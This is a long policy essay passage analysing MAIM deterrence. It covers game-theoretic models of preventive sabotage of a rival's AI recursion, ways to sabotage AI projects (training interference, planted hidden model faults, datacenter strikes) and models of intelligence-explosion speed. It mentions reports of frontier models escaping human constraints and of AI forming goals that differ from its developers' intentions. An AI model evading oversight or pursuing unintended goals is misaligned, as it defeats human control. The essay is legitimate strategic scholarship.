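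Debs and Monteiro conclude more generally that the larger the shift in power a state fears, the more tempted it is to attack a rival that may be doing nothing. This is a problem for MAIM's advocates, because describing recursion as a path to total dominance may persuade governments to take it seriously but also makes an attack look worthwhile on weaker evidence. The advocates' proposals for mutual transparency are a sensible answer, since in this theory the threat of attack keeps the peace only when states can see what their rivals are doing.

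### Would superintelligence bring domination?

Hendrycks and Khoja's view that sole possession of superintelligence could undo nuclear deterrence puts p₂ close to 1.

Fearon doubts that the odds would shift that much. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the great powers would remain vulnerable to nuclear attack even with superintelligence. To escape that vulnerability, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

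A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or choosing its moves at random, since even a superintelligence cannot predict a coin toss in a closed room if it has no way to get the information it needs. Fearon concludes that no leader could be highly confident of success.

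Fearon also considers transparent oceans, one of the two examples Hendrycks gave in the Lawfare interview. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could station them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy antisubmarine forces could not reach them. Hendrycks's other example was an effective missile defence, which a state could respond to by smuggling small nuclear devices into the enemy's territory or releasing underwater drones near its ports.

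North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but because it has a small nuclear arsenal, the United States can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival can outbid a much stronger opponent that has less to lose.

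If Fearon is right, p₂ stays well below 1, complete domination is out of reach, and the motive for preventive attack is much weaker. He sees little reason for "present-day panic" or for dangerous policies meant to stop a rival from getting there first.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, as Fearon acknowledges, countermeasures take time. A navy that had to move its submarines to a lake could hardly do so within a few months. Nuclear states could reduce this problem by preparing early, which would be less dangerous than planning to sabotage each other. Second, Fearon makes a strong case against fears of conquest, but he is mostly concerned with invasion and threats to vital interests. Even if nuclear weapons kept a state safe from conquest, it could still lose one lesser dispute after another to a rival with a far larger economy and better conventional weapons. This long decline resembles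 the bad peace that the declining state fears in his 1995 article.

However, a long decline may not lead to war if it is gradual enough. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps and to reach some fields well before others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories to make the resulting goods, so an advantage in AI might take years to become an advantage in power. In Powell's terms, no single step would be large enough to make bargaining fail, unless a recursion turned many steps into one.

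### What leaders believe

Governments will act on their own estimate of p₂, whether or not it is right. Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that decision-makers' expectations matter more for deterrence than how fast AI is actually advancing or what it would really do for the leading state. A leader who thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack even if Fearon's analysis was correct. Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that began a disastrous war because it despaired of its position in peacetime.

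A state's beliefs can also make it less likely to attack. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could effectively control a system built by a private American laboratory. On either view, sabotage would gain China little, and stealing the research would be more useful.

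Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* attributes two rounds of American restrictions on chip exports, in 2023 and January 2025, to the belief that reaching superintelligence first would bring a permanent and decisive advantage. The Trump administration repealed the 2025 rule that May. These restrictions show that officials will give up some trade to slow a rival down, though restricting trade is far less drastic than attacking.

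Technology executives helped spread the idea. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Only weeks later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, warned against an open bid for AI dominance. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do when its rival is already insecure, but he notes that companies have strong incentives to oversell it because large claims attract investment.

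Trump has expressed half of the outlook that MAIM assumes. He appears to believe that AI could decide the contest between the powers, but not that an American project could endanger Americans. In September 2026, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and dismissed warnings about the technology as concerning "things that won't happen". Two weeks later, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared the fear that AI could kill everyone to a hoax and said the United States was leading China "by a lot".

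But Trump expects the United States to stay ahead, and in the theory the country that attacks is the one that expects to lose ground. There is little evidence that Chinese leaders expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr finds that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. An analyst's introduction to Di Dongsheng's essay *China's AI Strategy* calls the American pursuit of superintelligence "messianic" and a costly, risky bet. If Chinese leaders also think the United States is wasting its money, they have no reason to stop it.

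A Chinese essay warns of a different danger, the loss of human control over AI. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), or "How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance", under the byline Qing Yuan. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. It adds that such risks cross borders quickly, so no country can manage them alone. The journal's website reran the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), or "What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"

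It is uncertain how much the *Qiushi* essay reflects official policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The Chinese term can also mean a looser "intelligence burst". Chinese laboratories are discussing the same methods that the *Qiushi* essay raises concerns about. Zhipu, a leading laboratory, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

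The essay offers little support for the domination motive. Its passage on unequal power is about developing countries that lack chips and data, and it never suggests that China might lose everything if the United States reached superintelligence first. It also rejects putting one country's security above that of others, and sabotage would be hard to reconcile with that position.

Public statements are imperfect evidence of what a government believes. A government considering sabotage would have good reason to hide its fears, and the incentive to bluff that Fearon described applies to AI as much as to armies. Still, the record of late 2026 does not show that China's leaders believe they must strike soon or be dominated.

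### Loss of control as a second motive

*Qiushi*'s warning points to a motive for attack other than the fear of domination. If A could permanently bind itself to an equal division of every stake, the commitment problem would disappear. B could then expect 5 from peace and 5 − c from war, so it would never attack.

Now add a chance q that A's recursion gets out of control at the start of the next period. If it does, B receives no further stakes and suffers an additional loss K. Suppose too that a war would end the project whoever won it. Waiting is then worth

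0.5 + 0.9[5(1 − q) − qK] = 5 − 0.9q(5 + K),

and B attacks if

q > c / [0.9(5 + K)].

If B would lose one stake in a war and a loss of control would bring no additional loss, B attacks once the chance of lost control exceeds 22 per cent. If the additional loss, K, is 10, equal to the value of all the stakes, the threshold falls to 7.4 per cent. A's binding promise does not change this risk because it covers only what A would do with a system that A controls.

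The prospect of heavy losses in war deters B less here. When B feared only losing its share, expected losses of four stakes were enough to rule out any attack. With K at 100, B would accept losing five stakes in a war to avoid a 5.3 per cent chance of lost control.

These results depend heavily on K, which nobody can measure. A government that counted human extinction as an almost unlimited loss would conclude that almost any probability justified an attack. Fearon raises a similar problem in his 2025 chapter, writing that if people may imagine any capability they like for AI, the only rational course is to destroy all work on it everywhere, at once and by force if necessary. Any argument for attack on these grounds therefore needs evidence that the particular project is likely to escape control. The war itself might be a catastrophe, which would make c very large as well.

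In the original model, only the declining state has a reason to strike, while it is still relatively strong. If the model includes the risk of losing control of AI, a leading state might also sabotage a careless follower to prevent an accident, even if the follower posed no threat to its position. Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons will remain powerful does not rule out this motive, because he says he has no considered view on whether AI systems could themselves threaten global security. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters governments but would not obviously deter an AI that no government controlled.

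The two governments could more easily agree about this danger, however, because an uncontrolled AI would also harm the state that built it. If both thought the risk was high, the builder would have its own reason to stop. Conflict is likely when the builder thinks the risk is low, or when it knowingly accepts a high risk because it would keep most of the gains from success while its rival shared the losses from failure. Good test results and outside inspection could settle a disagreement about the size of the risk. They could do much less to ease the rival's fear of domination, because a system that perfectly obeyed its owner could still be used against the rival.

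### Who is the aggressor

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr at RAND called the threat of sabotage coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that it was self-defence, and also argued that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They concede that few people see it that way now, but expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

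Existing law gives more support to the state under attack. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, but a preventive one usually is not. A state that struck before the norms had changed would have to show that it faced an imminent danger, and the models above would do little to show this. In Fearon's theory, B attacks because of what A will be able to demand later, and B may do so without expecting A to attack at all.

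The theory of preventive war also makes it harder to call the builder an aggressor, because a state can provoke such a war merely by growing, without any wish to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies plan to pursue recursion, and they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on the advantages it could bring. These are private American companies with commercial reasons to automate their research. If pursuing recursion counts as a bid for total power, the United States is likely to be the first aggressor and a Chinese attack on an American datacenter could be lawful self-defence, which no American government is likely to accept.

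Agreed rules could strengthen B's case for threatening force. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes a preemptive strike from the threat of force against a state that has broken well-defined safety standards. He suggests that such a threat might be justified if, for example, a state removed human oversight from AI systems doing high-risk research. If A had accepted a ban on unsupervised recursion and then broken it, B could point to a rule that A had recognised, rather than a standard that B had set alone.

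A state's claim to self-defence is strongest when it has evidence that a rival's project may escape control, has told the rival which activity it will not tolerate, and has given up that activity itself. Pursuing the project can then be wrong even if it is not aggression, because it exposes other countries to a danger they never accepted. A state that sabotages a rival's intelligence recursion while preparing its own has a much weaker claim, because it removes one source of danger but keeps another. Its rival would also have the same grounds for attacking it.

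## Whether sabotage would stop a recursion or only delay it

A government with good reason to sabotage a rival's recursion might still be unable to stop it. The rival will take this into account, and the prospect of losing a few months will deter it much less than that of never finishing.

### From espionage to open war

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the sabotage of a rival's AI project a "maiming attack" and arranges the options on an escalation ladder. Espionage comes first, because a state has to know what its rival is doing. The state could then secretly interfere with a model's training, launch overt cyberattacks, or bomb datacenters. The top of the ladder is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney adds the assassination of leading researchers and, at the far end, nuclear weapons, but expects China to be far less willing to take the extreme steps than the mild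 ones.

Abecassis at MIRI sees two reasons for a saboteur to escalate gradually. The builder gets a chance to back down at each step. The saboteur also cannot be sure that mild measures will work, and trying them first shows whether it needs harsher ones. But gradual escalation also gives the builder time to repair the damage and prepare for the next attack.

A simple model shows how much denial and punishment would each have to achieve. Let V be what finishing the project is worth to the builder, K what it still has to spend, s the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, and P any further punishment if it does. The builder gives up if

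K + sP > (1 − s)V.

If V is 100, K is 5 and there is no further punishment, sabotage deters only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent. If the saboteur can also inflict punishment worth 100, a chance of 48 per cent is enough. Abecassis similarly concludes, without the arithmetic, that denial is usually the more stable kind of deterrence but may be too weak unless it makes failure almost certain. If sabotage only causes delay, deterrence has to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

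In their RAND commentary of March 2025, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made the related objection that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or sabotage ends it. In the model, a builder that faces no further punishment has no reason to stop except to save its unspent money.

### Why AI projects look vulnerable

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already sabotage frontier AI development. This development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax". The supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Developers could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and effort they would otherwise spend on staying competitive.

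Delaney describes a less obvious kind of sabotage, in which China plants hidden faults in an American model or merely claims to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes, and would gain much less power from having it.

The claim about lax security may not hold for long. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can already use proven technology to build datacenters that protect models from the most capable foreign governments. The design uses strict partitions, one-way data links, and mathematical proofs that critical parts behave as intended. It covers inference, which means running finished models, but not the training of new ones. However, the AI researchers in a recursion would themselves be finished models, so datacenters like these could protect them from hackers.

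These defences would not stop a missile or a drone, and recent strikes give some evidence of the damage such weapons can do. Drones hit two of Amazon's datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon told customers the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting had caused water damage. The repairs would take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

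Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reports that Amazon urged customers to move critical tasks out of the region. Work that could be moved did not have to wait for the repairs. A frontier AI developer would find moving harder, because few other sites have enough of the right chips. The case is also poor evidence of whether a state would attack a superpower in peacetime, since Iran was already at war with the United States and the datacenters were in smaller countries.

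### Backups and hundreds of targets

Abecassis doubts that interference with training would achieve much. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice, and they could go back to the last version saved before the attack. They would lose about a month if it took them that long to notice.

Attacks on hardware tend to damage only part of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A similar weapon would have to work against different kinds of chips run by different operators, who could limit the damage by switching off the power.

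Partial damage might not slow a recursion much, because the AI researchers and their experiments would both run on chips. If the pace of research is proportional to the number of chips, a lab working at ten times the human pace would still work at almost nine times that pace after losing 11 per cent of its chips. It would have to lose nine-tenths of them to fall back to the human pace. However, losing one very large datacenter could slow the lab more than losing the same number of chips elsewhere, if the lab needed that datacenter to train its next model.

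In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both slowed down but neither stopped. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even bombing halted AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was small. The result of such a game depends on how much damage its designers and players think an attack would do, so it is better evidence of what people expect than of what would happen.

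The RAND commentary raised the problem of scale, and Mazarr, who co-wrote it, later repeated that without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" on the other's territory. This objection is strong if the attacker wants to stop all advanced AI work, but weaker if the attacker only wants to stop the largest training runs, because, as Delaney notes, computing power is still very centralized.

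The AIs doing the research in a recursion could run in many ordinary datacenters, but training each new generation would probably require a very large one. An attacker that destroyed the largest sites might delay the next generation, but the current generation could keep looking for better methods. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could rebuild or move their training, and may depend less on any single site as they learn to spread training across several.

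### What a delay is worth

A delay can still be valuable if the rivals are close together. Suppose that the leader is six months ahead and starts a recursion that speeds up its research tenfold. The follower continues at the ordinary pace and starts its own recursion six months later, when it reaches the same point. By then the leader has made 60 months' worth of ordinary progress. If sabotage has stopped the leader for d months in the meantime, its advantage is only

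10 × (6 − d) months of ordinary progress.

| Delay to the leader | Leader's advantage when the follower starts its own recursion |
|---|---|
| None | 60 months of ordinary progress |
| 2 months | 40 months |
| 4 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | None |

Each month of delay removes ten months of ordinary progress from the leader's advantage. A saboteur that fears domination therefore needs only to delay the leader by about as long as the original lead, not to end the project permanently. This is easier when the lead is short.

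The timing of the attack matters too. Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could prevent the attack altogether. In the example, a leader that worked undisturbed for two months would already have made 20 months' worth of progress. Some of that progress might be in cyberdefence, and the mild measures a saboteur had planned to start with might no longer work.

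The example also assumes that the leader does not strike back. If retaliation delays the follower by r months, the leader's advantage becomes 10 × (6 − d + r). If each side delays the other by six months, the leader keeps its original 60-month advantage. Both countries then reach the same position six months later than they would have without sabotage, much as they did in the tabletop exercises.

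An equal delay could still help both sides if they used the time to negotiate or make their systems safer. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared risks that build up over time, such as AI with the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation. But two governments may find it hard to start talks during a sabotage campaign, and neither would want to share safety research that might reveal weaknesses in its systems.

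### When several places hold the model

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which anyone with access can copy. To erase a model, a saboteur would have to find and destroy every copy. A saboteur with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others, would have a 59 per cent chance of destroying them all if there were five, but only a 12 per cent chance if there were twenty. Research methods are even harder to erase because people remember them.

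Once there are many copies, the saboteur can still attack the chips and electricity that run them. The weights are useless without chips, so a large enough attack could stop the work for a time. Blocking the supply of new chips would work more slowly, since the builder could keep using the ones it had. A hidden fault would spread to every copy made after the sabotage.

Copies may also reach the rival. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A commenter defending *Superintelligence Strategy* under their essay suggested that theft is itself a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between states. That is true for a state that fears domination, although Delaney points out that China might lack the chips to keep up even with the same model. But theft doesn't help a state that fears losing control of AI, because it lets a second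 government run the same dangerous system.

Sabotage is therefore likely to be most effective before a lab has a model that can do the research on its own. After that, an attack can slow the work, but the lab can resume it with the same model once it has enough chips. This is a problem for a red line at recursion, which calls for an attack only when such models are already doing the research.

### Whether a state would dare to attack

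The threat of retaliation may deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility. They cite the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which declared that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American datacenter would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

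Delaney adds that if China fired long-range missiles at the United States, the Americans apparently could not tell that the warheads were conventional. AI infrastructure is also so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it could look like the start of a larger attack. No two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major war directly against each other.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that a vague threat can deter. Generals have indicated that the United States would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tried to find out where that line is. But if the warning deters attacks on the American power grid, it may also deter attacks on American datacenters. Although the example supports their view of vague red lines, it weakens their case that a rival would dare to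 enforce one against the United States.

A saboteur could choose attacks too small or too well hidden to provoke a nuclear response. But Mueller notes, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that attacks subtle enough to conceal or deny may also do less damage. The attacks a state would most readily carry out may therefore be less likely to stop a recursion than larger or more open ones.

Doubts about success also make governments less willing to strike. Comparing the proposal with mutual assured destruction, Wildeford and Delaney contrast nuclear weapons, which would almost certainly devastate their target, with maiming attacks, which remain largely theoretical. A government might accept a serious risk of war to prevent its own subjugation, but it is much less likely to do so for an attack that might delay its rival by only a few months. Governments also treat training an AI model as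 normal and bombing a datacenter as outrageous, which further discourages an attack.

Wildeford and Delaney therefore describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its datacenters, promises massive retaliation, and keeps its progress secret. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines, and it would preserve the possibility of an outright American victory. The secrecy is its weakest part, because a rival that cannot see what a project is doing may assume the worst and attack on suspicion, as in models of preventive war.

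RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios for preventive military action and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. MAIM relies mainly on the second kind of attack. A state that already has AGI might also be better at sabotage, so the country most threatened by a recursion may be the least able to stop it.

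### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller considers how a state could protect its AI projects. One approach, "protect and preempt", is to make attacks likely to fail. A state can conceal or harden its datacenters, shoot down incoming weapons, and keep spare capacity so that the loss of one site doesn't stop the work. It can also attack the enemy's forces first, at the risk of starting a war. Defence is expensive whether or not anyone attacks, and it does little good if it leaves weak points, because the attacker can choose where to strike. If an attack costs almost nothing, as some cyberattacks might, a rival may try it even with a small chance of success.

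"Threaten and respond" relies on punishment, which can be cheaper for a country that already has powerful armed forces. Threatening to destroy the attacker's AI sector in return may not be enough to deter an attack. Mueller compares a state that is losing the AI race to a chess player who would gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The threatened retaliation therefore has to be more severe, which makes it less credible. One way to make it more credible is to build datacenters near cities, where an attack would kill more people and a strong response would be more likely. Delaney advises governments that want MAIM to work to build them in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and a strong response would be less likely.

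Under "reassure and reward", a state tries to make peace more attractive to its rival. It might share technology, open its projects to inspection or deliberately leave its datacenters vulnerable. Leaving them vulnerable reassures a rival only if the rival believes an attack could do serious damage, and Mueller doubts this would be simple to arrange in the United States. American AI infrastructure is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to several private companies. The government would have to persuade these companies to leave their property open to foreign attack.

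Mueller recommends combining the approaches but warns that some measures conflict. A country cannot make its datacenters as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable enough to reassure its rival. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since given priority to protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* proposes making American AI infrastructure resilient enough to deter attacks, without trying to win the race or slow it.

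If both powers followed that advice, the threat of sabotage would deter them much less. Barnett and Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only while states can see each other's projects and disrupt them. Security would have to keep terrorists from getting the models but still be weak enough for rival governments to get in. They think these conditions probably hold today, when frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but may not last. They also consider the risk of war in such a standoff high.

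### Making recursion less attractive

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. Threatening sabotage specifically against recursion gives a rival a reason to choose less risky methods. Protecting a recursion would also divert money and effort from research. If a rival hardened its project while refusing to negotiate or open it to inspection, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its intentions.

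The first of these points is the most persuasive. In the earlier model, the builder could only finish the project or give it up. Suppose it can also choose a slower method that keeps people in charge, costs the same, and is worth 60 to the builder, compared with 100 for a recursion. If its rival would not sabotage the slower method, the builder does better to choose it when sabotage has more than a 40 per cent chance of stopping a recursion. If the slower method were worth 90, the chance would only have to exceed 10 per cent, and both thresholds are much easier to reach than 95 per cent.

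The result depends on how the builder values the slower method. A government that expects to lose the race unless it automates research completely may see little value in the slower method. The saboteur must also leave that method alone, even if it produces a large lead. If the saboteur would attack any successful project, the builder has no reason to choose the slower method over recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja's point about cost is sound in the short term, but the money a builder spends on hardening its datacenters and spreading its work across more sites makes later attacks less likely to succeed. Hardening also doesn't clearly show that a state wants to dominate others. A responsible developer would want strong security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its models, and RAND recommends secure datacenters even for ordinary uses such as emergency response.

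The reply saves part of the case for a red line at recursion. States could use the threat of sabotage to make recursion slower, more expensive and less attractive than other methods. A delay about as long as the leader's advantage could also ease the fear of domination. Delay would do much less to ease the fear of losing control, because a lab that resumed its recursion six months later would run the same risk unless it had used those months to make the system safer.

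## How long a recursion would take

Sabotage takes time to prepare and carry out, so it works only if the recursion is slow enough. If AI systems went from automating research to superintelligence in days, a rival could not notice, decide and attack before the process finished. If it took many years, no single month would look dangerous enough to justify an attack, and the rival could use those years to catch up. A red line at recursion can therefore work only if the speed of the process, usually called takeoff speed, falls between these extremes.

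Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections give "months to years" for a recursion to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They were answering an essay by Abecassis at MIRI, to which they attribute a timescale of days to weeks, but the essay gives no such figure. Abecassis writes that others find it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, and that the monitoring and response speed a rival would need seem practically unattainable. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, the inspections they propose could support an earlier red line.

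Mazarr expects the thousand small steps described earlier rather than a sudden transition, and thinks superintelligence will probably need new training methods, which would make progress more uneven. In biology and strategic decision-making, cause and effect are too tangled for more intelligence to bring proportional gains. But Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could make the transition more abrupt if one emerged, and a recursion is the most obvious candidate.

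Mazarr's argument is stronger about power than about software. A laboratory's models could improve very fast while factories, clinical trials and armies changed slowly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, take the prospect of an explosion seriously, but they accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. A rival would therefore have to judge both how fast the software is improving, which determines how long it has to act, and the slower growth in power, which determines how much it has to fear.

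### The growth model

Economists typically model the software side by holding the number of chips fixed and assuming that AI does all the research. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a lab gets from each chip, so doubling it lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware.

Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Discoveries usually become harder to make, and r reflects how quickly that happens. To double efficiency once, the lab must multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the lab has twice as many AI researchers to do it. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is

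2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is above 1, each takes less time than the last. The table gives illustrative figures for ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, assuming the first takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth alone |
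|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 160 months | 43 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months | about 1 month |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months | 4 days |

Three months is a reasonable starting point, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has halved roughly that often since 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured the decline, and *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) puts it at about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and sellers' profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to software progress.

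When r is 2, the first five doublings take more than eight months and the last five take about six weeks. A rival that waited for unmistakable evidence of an explosion would see most of it in those six weeks.

Ten doublings would give a lab a thousand times as many AI researchers, each no cleverer than before, which need not amount to superintelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a "labour explosion" and treats such models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which supplies more research per chip, from greater capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Neither approach establishes how many doublings lie between an automated lab and a system that could dominate a rival state.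 The model is more useful for showing whether progress would speed up or fade than for predicting a date.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on a study by Ho and Whitfill, who found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 using historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The simpler model above, with its three-month first doubling, reaches that pace in about 25 months if r is 1.2 and about 10 months if r is 1.9.

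The whole range is above 1, which favours an explosion. But the uncertainty is substantial, there is little data, and the lower estimate is close enough to 1 that a modest error would change the conclusion.

Algorithms that work better at larger scale could inflate estimates of r, as Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). Analysts commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose a lab discovers a method that barely helps small models but greatly helps large ones, and then trains a much larger model. The measured efficiency gain comes partly from the extra chips, which a lab would not have in a recursion driven by software alone.

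Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much computing power as in 2025. Matching that model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken about 3.3 times as much computing power as it used. At the 2025 level of computing power, the new algorithms would have brought only a 2.5-fold gain. Because r depends on growth rates, using the smaller gain would multiply r by about 0.76. An estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.4 and still imply acceleration, while an estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9 and imply a slowdown.

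Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before computing power has grown much. This is a guess about what companies do internally, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it. Until they do, a government could not safely assume that r is above or below 1.

### Why chips could slow it down

However many AI researchers a lab has, they must share its chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues write that the limited data suggest better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if the necessary experiments grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether the experiments need to grow that much. Small experiments may reveal little about very large models, but researchers already extrapolate from small scales and could get better at it.

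How long a recursion would take depends partly on how easily research labour can replace chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two economic models. In the first, labour and computing power were substitutes, so a lab with plenty of one could make do with less of the other. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier AI models, they were complements, so a shortage of either limited progress.

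A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let L be research labour and C computing power, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. Research output is

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose automation multiplies labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. If σ is 2, research output rises 30-fold. If σ is 1, where the formula becomes √(LC), output rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, output not quite doubles, and even unlimited labour could not more than double it.

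In the middle case, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce but raises research output only by a factor of the square root of 2. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − ½) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. If r describes the returns to labour and chips together, every central estimate between 1.2 and 1.9 implies a slowdown. With the same three-month start, ten doublings take about 105 months at r = 1.2, compared with 19 in the original growth model.

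Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same middle assumption, that labour and chips matter equally, to interpret METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. That would take four to nine times as much research labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates that the doubling took about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

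*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that this result counts against the extreme view of the bottleneck, on which extra labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. The result does not test the more moderate view that chips will cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones. Davidson writes that whether there will be an explosion "could still go either way."

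Chips are one constraint, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two more, shortages of data and of human labour for any parts of research that AI cannot do. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Labs can make their own data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but fields such as biology may depend on slower feedback from the physical world.

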